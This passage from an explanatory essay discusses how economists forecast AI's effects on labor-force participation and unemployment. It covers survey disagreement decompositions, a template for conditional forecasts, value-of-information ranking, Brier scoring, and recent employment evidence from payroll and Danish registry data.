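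| Standard deviation of economists' mean participation forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| With rapid AI progress | about 2.6 points | about 4.9 points |
| Without it | about 1.0 points | about 4.1 points |

The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to different beliefs about the effects of "highly capable AI systems", which is too strong a conclusion for 2050. An economist who expects more early retirement would forecast lower participation in every scenario, and the method would count the difference as response disagreement even if she thought AI had no effect on jobs.

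The split between two forecasters can separate these beliefs:

response part = difference in forecasts without rapid progress + average P × difference in the expected effect of rapid progress

The first term includes aging, immigration and the effects of less capable AI. The second is closer to what people usually mean by a disagreement about AI and jobs. Karger and colleagues could calculate both terms for every pair from the answers they already have.

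The results for 2030 are more convincing. Economists disagree much more about a world with rapid progress than about one without it, so most of that difference seems to concern AI. But the forecasts are for participation at the start of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of the year. Economists who picture different arrival dates will therefore allow different amounts of time for layoffs, as the invented forecasters Dev and Eva did. This disagreement about timing also ends up in the response term.

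Each scenario also bundles several capabilities, so people could picture different AI when given the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this would weaken their case against Cunningham. They reply that the written explanations suggest a broadly shared understanding, and that most people who departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, by assuming better cognitive AI and worse robots. The explanations also relied heavily on economic considerations, such as adoption lags and demographics.

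This reply makes very different interpretations unlikely. It is weaker evidence against differences of degree, since two people can both assume "faster cognitive progress" and mean quite different amounts. Timelines would matter as much as the economic response for participation in either year only if about half of the measured disagreement about the response were actually disagreement about AI.

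Another objection comes from *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about another survey that used these scenarios. The post argues that even the slow scenario describes AI that is at or near human-level general intelligence. Respondents had to choose the best match, so someone who expected almost no progress would have to choose "slow", as would someone who expected exactly what that scenario describes, and the probabilities would not show their disagreement. The objection is now weaker for software, where AI agents in late 2026 could already do longer tasks than the slow scenario requires for 2030, but it remains stronger for household robots.

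### Economists and technologists

Cunningham compared economists with technologists, and the survey included few people with extreme views. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample and scenarios may have missed people who expect the fastest progress.

Adding more people with fast timelines would not be enough to reverse the result. A technologist who gave rapid progress a 70 percent chance but otherwise agreed with the economists would forecast participation only about 2 points lower than they do in 2050. The gap would become large if the technologist also expected a much bigger effect on jobs:

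| | Chance of rapid progress | 2050 participation with it | Without it | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical economist | 14% | 55% | 58.7% | 58.2% |
| Invented technologist | 70% | 25% | 58.7% | 35.1% |

The formula divides this 23.1-point gap almost evenly, into a timeline part of 10.5 points and a response part of 12.6. This split can mislead, because most of the gap depends on both disagreements together. If the economist adopted only the technologist's probability, her forecast would fall by 2.1 points. If she adopted only the technologist's view of what rapid progress does to jobs, it would fall by 4.2. The remaining 16.8 points of the gap close only if she adopts both. Both people could truthfully call the other's timeline a major reason for the gap, but new evidence about timelines alone would barely change the economist's forecast.

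Cunningham has since argued in *Taking AGI Literally* that economists underestimate what very capable AI would do. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He imagines 100 million human-equivalent AI workers, doubling every year. In a standard growth model, output would soon nearly double each year too, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

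Slow adoption would delay this less than it might seem. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, so that half the gap takes about 20 years to close. If potential output doubles every year, it will be 32 times its starting level after five years. Closing 3.5 percent of the gap would then add more than the economy's entire initial output in a single year.

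He finds the survey's forecasts hard to reconcile with this. Its rapid scenario seems close to his definition of AGI and leaves another twenty years for further progress, yet economists expect growth in the late 2040s to be only 1.5 percentage points higher than in the slow scenario. Some people told him that forecasts were moderate because AGI could either raise or lower output. He replies that this should make the ranges much wider at both ends. But the economists' 10th percentile for growth is higher with rapid progress (1 percent) than in their unconditional forecast (0.4 percent).

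This appears to be a disagreement about how the economy will respond to AI, because Cunningham and the economists expect different growth from similar AI. But he isn't sure how much of it comes from different definitions of AGI. When other economists argue that some tasks will remain bottlenecks, he answers that AI which leaves bottlenecks for humans isn't yet AGI. An economist who expects insurers to need human negotiators for decades has a long timeline under that broad definition, but expects a weak economic response under a narrower one, such as the survey's.

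Some disputes therefore appear to be one kind of disagreement or another depending on the definition. Cunningham's draft also doesn't address the variance decomposition or settle what would happen to jobs. He accepts that people might still work as teachers or therapists if customers preferred humans, even while output grew explosively.

### A later panel with faster timelines

Karger and colleagues compared economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-median probability with those who gave it a lower one. The first group tended to forecast slightly higher growth and lower participation, but the two groups' distributions overlapped substantially. If timelines drove most of the disagreement, the groups' forecasts should have differed more clearly.

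The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts about AI, asked a second group of respondents a shorter version of the same questions between February 9 and March 2, 2026. This group included 54 economists and 51 computer scientists, and the economists' median probability of rapid progress was twice as high as in the main survey.

| Median forecast | Economists, main survey | Economists, LEAP | Computer scientists, LEAP |
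|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Participation in 2030 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| Participation in 2030, rapid progress | 59.3% | 59.7% | 57.4% |
| Participation in 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

If conditional forecasts had stayed the same, the LEAP economists' faster timelines would have lowered their forecast of participation in 2050 by roughly half a point. Instead, their median forecast was 1.7 points higher than the median in the main survey. The computer scientists thought rapid progress was less likely than the LEAP economists did, but expected it to reduce participation much more. A quarter of the computer scientists forecast participation of 30 percent or lower in 2050 if progress was rapid.

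These comparisons support the claim that views about the response matter more, but they don't show what happens when a person's timeline changes. LEAP recruited different people, so its higher probabilities may reflect who answered as well as when they answered. An economist who moved from 10 to 20 percent might also revise their conditional forecasts, perhaps after seeing employers adopt AI faster than expected. Researchers would need to ask the same people again to find out. LEAP's answers also predate most of the progress of 2026, including the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines in November.

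### What people argue about when they argue about jobs

Surveys require people to fit their beliefs into scenarios, but researchers can also examine the reasons people give in conversation. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract arguments about AI's risks from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and early 2026. They found 120 conclusions about employment, of which 66 were optimistic and 36 pessimistic.

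The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. Only 869 of the 2,358 pairs, or 37 percent, contradicted each other. In the rest, one person could have held both conclusions.

For the pairs that did conflict, the models identified the underlying claims in dispute. On average, 47.8 percent of these claims were forecasts, 37.8 percent were about cause and effect, 7.5 percent were about present facts, and 6.7 percent were about values.

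The 47.8 percent includes forecasts about the economy as well as about timelines. The category covers both a claim that AI will write all software by 2028 and a claim that new occupations will replace the old ones. Koçak and colleagues describe the central dispute about jobs as "continuity versus rupture". Optimists expect new work to offset the losses, as it has in the past. Many pessimists reply that AI can do cognitive work itself, which leaves displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into. That dispute is partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about whether the economy will create work that AI can't do.

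Timelines hardly appear in the disagreement between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio, so evidence about when the next AI system will arrive would not settle any of it. Both expect automation to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without new policies. They also disagree about values, including whether a transition that helps people on average still calls for urgent action.

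The podcast's guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and they spoke at different times. Dalio's interview was in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and Altman's was in 2023. Comparing interviews from different years can make the speakers appear to disagree about the future when they were looking at different AI systems.

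## Stating, checking and revising a conditional forecast

If forecasters all write down the same few items, they can quickly see whether they are picturing different AI systems. The table below lists those items, with answers that an economist might have given in December 2026. The numbers are invented, except for the search time, which is the median answer in the survey by Korinek and colleagues.

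| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability condition | US businesses can buy an AI system that passes the 500-task office test described earlier |
| Arrival date | By December 31, 2028; if it arrives by then, equally likely at any time in 2027 or 2028 |
| Adoption lag | Two years from arrival to the first job losses, after which AI displaces 2 percent of the labor force a year |
| Re-employment time | Eight months on average |
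| Outcome if AI meets the condition | US unemployment of 5.1 percent in December 2030 (80 percent range: 3.6 to 7.0) |
| Outcome if it doesn't | 4.2 percent (80 percent range: 3.2 to 5.7) |
| Probability of the condition, and whose estimate it is | 25 percent, the economist's own |
| What would count against the forecast | AI passes the test in 2027, but at the end of 2030 employers still replace nearly every office worker who quits; or laid-off office workers usually find jobs within three months |

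The 5.1 percent comes from the simple formula for extra unemployment. By December 2030, displacement will have lasted between zero and two years, depending on when the AI arrived. Averaging the formula over those possibilities gives 0.9 points, which the economist adds to the 4.2 percent she expects otherwise. Her unconditional forecast is 0.25 × 5.1 + 0.75 × 4.2, or about 4.4 percent.

She chose December 2030 because it is two years after the deadline. Under her assumptions, no one could have lost a job by then to AI that arrived in 2029. If she had forecast unemployment in 2032 instead, her figure for "doesn't meet the condition by 2028" would have had to include job losses from AI that arrived slightly late.

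Filling in every line can also reveal an implausible assumption. Ana, one of the invented forecasters from the first section, expected 2030 unemployment of 9 percent if AI arrived by the end of 2028 and 4.5 percent otherwise. With the lag and search time in the table, AI would have to displace about 17 million people a year, nearly 10 percent of the labor force, to produce that difference. If Ana doesn't believe that, she has to lower her 9 percent forecast or explain why employers would act sooner or searches would take longer.

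The form needs its last line because the outcome alone can mislead. Even a well-judged 80 percent range misses one time in five. Errors can also cancel out. If AI displaced people twice as fast as the economist expected but they found jobs in half the expected time, extra unemployment would be 1.1 points instead of 0.9, and her forecast would look good even though both assumptions were wrong. Korinek and colleagues point out that researchers can potentially measure each of these inputs, including how long displaced workers take to find jobs, so a forecaster could check them separately.

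An economist with no view about AI progress can use someone else's probability if it is for the same condition as her forecast. Neither the 14 percent that economists gave the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues nor the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent fits the office test, because both are for much more capable AI. If no suitable estimate exists, the economist can publish the two conditional forecasts without a probability, as long as she doesn't also publish an average of them.

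### Choosing a few informative conditions

A forecaster could write a form for hundreds of possible AI developments, but most would barely change anyone's employment forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, developed a way to find the few that matter. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

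The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability for the final outcome, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that probability a lot. Most interviews covered three successive dates, so that the events formed a path toward the outcome. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding what had happened. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds about the final outcome.

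The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. If c is the event and q is the current probability of the final outcome, then

value of information = P(c) × D(probability of the outcome if c happens) + (1 − P(c)) × D(probability if c doesn't happen)

D(p) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

D measures how far a new probability p is from the old probability q. Dividing the result by its largest possible value, −q × ln q − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q), gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

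The same formula works for jobs. Suppose the economist wants to know whether unemployment will be at least 6 percent in December 2030, and gives this a 12 percent chance. She considers three conditions:

| Possible condition | Its probability | Chance of 6% unemployment if it happens | Chance if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the office test by the end of 2028 | 25% | 24% | 8% | 5.5% |
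| AI runs several large insurers with no staff by the end of 2028 | 1% | 60% | 11.5% | 1.8% |
| A new model takes first place on a popular benchmark in 2027 | 95% | 12.1% | 10.1% | Less than 0.1% |

The event involving the insurers would change her mind most if it happened, but it probably won't happen by 2028. The benchmark will almost certainly have a new leader, so she would learn almost nothing from seeing one. The office test is the best choice because its result is both uncertain and relevant.

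McCaslin and colleagues found that questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But even the best question in the study, set for 2050, would remove only 6.3 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, and the best one for 2030 would remove 3.6 percent. A few good conditions will therefore leave most of the uncertainty, so the ranges on the form should still be wide.

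The evidence for the method is thin. Only eight people rated most of the questions, some of them in under a minute each, and extinction is a harder subject than unemployment. The process also took a lot of work, and interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events despite the 10 percent threshold. An economist could do a smaller version by interviewing five people who disagree about jobs and writing one or two questions from each interview.

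People can also disagree about which conditions are informative. The superforecasters, who were skeptical about extinction, learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the worried experts also valued questions about AI's capabilities and whether researchers could control it. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues use a second measure, the *value of discrimination*, which estimates how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. If two economists agree about timelines but disagree about re-employment, a question about how quickly laid-off call center workers find jobs could score well on this measure, while a question about the next AI model would score near zero.

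### Scoring the branch that occurs

At the end of 2028, anyone can check whether AI has passed the office test. Two years later, they can check the forecast for whichever branch occurred. If AI fails the test, nobody can check the 5.1 percent forecast, because it applies only if AI passes.

The *Brier score*, a simple way to score probabilities, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AI passes the test and unemployment then reaches 6 percent, the economist's 24 percent forecast scores (0.24 − 1)² = 0.58. If AI passes but unemployment stays lower, it scores 0.24² = 0.06. Since she believes the probability is 24 percent, she expects an average score of 0.18. She would expect a worse score if she exaggerated and reported 50 percent (0.25) or tried to sound reassuring and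 reported zero (0.24).

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score remains proper when it applies only to the branch that occurs, because the economist can't change her score for one branch by misreporting the other. But she has little reason to think hard about unlikely branches. If she gives a condition a 1 percent chance, she is 99 percent sure that nobody will score her forecast for it.

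The 25 percent probability given to the condition needs a separate score. Otherwise, a forecaster who was badly wrong about AI progress could still have a perfect record, because only the forecasts for the world that occurred would be scored.

One result can't show whether a 24 percent forecast was good, since events with that probability happen about a quarter of the time. Forecasters need many results, preferably soon. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions based on the extinction study, pairs the final outcome with four earlier indicators. The series opened in August 2024 and doesn't close until July 2100. Employment forecasters can get results much sooner. For example, they could ask whether the number of customer service representatives under 25 will fall by at least 10 percent during 2028 if AI passes an easier version of the office test, with an 80 percent success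 rate, by the end of 2027. Separate forecasts for 20 occupations would give 20 results by early 2029, though one recession could affect them all.

A forecaster's results on these nearer questions would show whether they understand how quickly employers respond to AI that already exists. That speed is only one of the assumptions behind a forecast for 2040, so good results wouldn't prove that someone can forecast that year.

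### Revising the forecast

Suppose new AI systems improve faster than the economist expected, and she doubles the probability of the condition. A year later, a study finds that laid-off office workers take twelve months to find jobs instead of eight. Her record would look like this:

| Reason for the revision | Chance that AI meets the condition | Unemployment if it does | Unemployment if it doesn't | Unconditional forecast |
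|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 25% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.43% |
| Faster AI progress | 50% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.65% |
| Longer job searches | 50% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 4.75% |

Progress in AI changes the weights, and evidence about job searches changes the conditional forecast. If she had published only the last column, readers would have seen two small increases without knowing that the first came from news about AI and the second from evidence about job searches.

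The AI Futures Project's November 2026 revision is a real case in which a forecaster should change only the weights on arrival dates. An economist might reasonably raise the chance of early arrival on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but that evidence doesn't show how long a claims clerk takes to find another job.

The rule has two exceptions. First, if the economist became convinced that AI would pass the test in mid-2027, rather than at some unknown time in 2027 or 2028, displacement would have lasted a year and a half by December 2030. She should then raise her conditional forecast from 5.1 to 5.4 percent, even though her economic assumptions have not changed. Second, the same news can affect both parts of the forecast. If a new AI system could connect itself to an insurer's records, AI might pass the office test sooner and the adoption lag might be shorter.

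Whatever the reason for a revision, the old version should remain available with its date. Scorers can then credit forecasters who were right in 2026 as well as those who caught up in 2030.

### What current employment data can settle

The best-known evidence on AI's early effects comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

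Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

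The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring, and base pay showed little sign of adjusting. The shortfall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to assist with their work. The shortfall remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, or accounted for interest rates and remote work.

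Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. This could mean that something else is hurting educated workers, or that AI affects jobs by replacing what people learn in school. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

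Danish data allow a comparison of firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with government records of their pay and hours. The latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had changed workers' average earnings and hours by no more than 2 percent in either direction. Even workers who used chatbots every day or reported large time savings earned about the same as they would have otherwise.

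Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at the same rates as other workplaces. This weakens the case that AI caused the Danish decline and raises doubts about whether it caused the American one.

It doesn't rule AI out, however. A firm might stop hiring trainees because it expects AI to replace them, before adopting any itself, or it might lose customers to a competitor that uses AI. A comparison of adopters with other firms would miss both effects. The Danish employment data also end in December 2024, before workers widely used reasoning models or AI agents, so they are evidence about the response to chatbots.

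More recent results from other countries partly fit both studies. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. The German ifo Institute's new indicator, described in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), shows falling employment among people starting careers in exposed occupations but stable employment overall.

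Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among new US graduates in June, July and August 2026. They found no jump compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

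This is consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who can't get a software job and works in a restaurant counts as employed but not as a young software developer. Dominski and colleagues also found that most of the decline among young workers came from those without a college degree, whom a study of graduates leaves out.

These studies show that AI hadn't caused large job losses across the US economy by mid-2026, so any forecast that it would have done so by then was wrong. They also support the assumption that employers respond to AI by cutting hiring before they lay people off. They can't show when AI will pass the office test or what employers will do with AI that is much better than today's. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses data from 41 countries to separate two effects of AI adoption, higher productivity across the firm and changes in the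 tasks each type of worker does. That separation could help forecasters decide which past results apply to more capable AI.

### Why the scenarios look alike until 2028

Current data also can't show which of the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues is closest to the truth, because all three start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The model's equations give these figures for the end of 2027 and the start of 2030:

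| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Share of all work done with AI, end of 2027 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Share of all work done with AI, start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cognitive employment from mid-2026 to the end of 2027, if workers could move freely | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| The same fall to the start of 2030 | 0.5% | 4.3% | 22.8% |

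At the end of 2027, the modest and substantial scenarios differ by only 0.7 percent of cognitive employment, or roughly 700,000 jobs. The labor force shrank by more than that in the year to November 2026, so changes unrelated to AI could easily hide the difference. Even in the extreme scenario, more than four fifths of the fall comes in the last two years. Until the end of 2027, employers in that scenario could make most of their cuts by not replacing people who quit.

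The share of work done with AI separates the scenarios sooner. By the end of 2027, it is more than three times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. A forecaster who wants an early warning should therefore watch what AI can do and how much employers use it. Low unemployment in 2027 should not be treated as evidence against severe disruption in 2030. The fall in young workers' employment doesn't help choose between the scenarios, because the model doesn't distinguish workers by age.

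### Employment forecasting as a machine learning problem

Lee (2026), in *Position*, argues that machine learning researchers should treat predicting AI's effects on labor as a core problem in their field. Economists have good tools for explaining the effects of past technologies, but AI keeps changing the tasks, jobs and firms that their models describe. Machine learning researchers have long studied how to make predictions when new data no longer resemble the old. They also routinely define a target in advance, test predictions on data the model hasn't seen, and check whether stated uncertainty matches actual errors.

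He wants separate forecasts of capability, adoption, changes in how people organize work, and total employment, rather than one model of the whole labor market. Each forecast would have its own time horizon and regular evaluation. They closely match the lines of the form. He expects progress to be difficult because companies keep most data on AI use private, official surveys have falling response rates and long delays, and cause and effect run both ways. A labor shortage can lead firms to invest in AI, and AI can reduce their need for workers.

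Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*. They gave language models past data on job postings in 55 sectors and compared the models' forecasts with later postings. They kept the two periods strictly separate, because a model whose training data covers 2024 isn't forecasting 2024. Accuracy varied widely between sectors and time horizons. Their other dataset, on AI-related jobs around the world, had only 80 data points.

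A shortage of data limits this approach. Researchers can score thousands of forecasts about job postings or whether an AI system completes a task. But AI will first pass the office test only once, so they will have a single outcome for the US unemployment rate to score and no earlier case to learn from. Machine learning methods are therefore likely to help more with the capability and adoption lines of the form than with the final outcome.

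### Objections to conditional forecasts

Many users want one number. A state budget office has to enter a single figure for unemployment insurance costs, and a minister may not read a form with eight lines. The economist can give them 4.4 percent, followed in the same sentence by the 25 percent chance of a world in which she expects 5.1. She can also offer a formula:

unemployment in December 2030 = 4.2 + 0.9 × the probability that AI passes the test by the end of 2028

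A budget office that trusts a different AI forecaster can enter that person's probability and recalculate the forecast without the economist's help. Some readers will still repeat the 5.1 percent figure without its condition, as they did with other scenarios, and no format can fully prevent that.

Another objection is that the number of branches grows too quickly. Five yes-or-no conditions produce 32 combinations, each with its own forecast. Participants in the survey by Karger and colleagues needed an average of eight hours with only three scenarios. Forecasters can keep the work manageable by creating separate branches only for conditions that would greatly reduce uncertainty or change what a user does. The forecast ranges can account for everything else, such as an ordinary recession. This loses some information, because two developments might be harmless alone but damaging together. A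 forecaster who suspects this should make the combination a separate condition.

The most serious objection to conditional forecasts is that they let forecasters avoid being wrong. Someone who predicts 20 percent unemployment "if we get real AGI" can always reply that the AI we got wasn't real AGI. A named test, a deadline and an independent judge prevent that excuse. Scoring the probability of the condition discourages forecasters from exaggerating how likely it is, and requiring a second forecast for the case where the condition isn't met means something can always be checked. A forecaster's published record should show how many of their conditions were met. If someone has made 30 conditional forecasts and only one condition has been met, readers will know the record contains almost no evidence of skill.

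These replies don't fully answer the objection. If AI never passes the office test, nobody can find out whose forecast of what would follow was right. An unconditional forecast has the same problem because it relies on the same untested belief, and it also hides that belief from readers.
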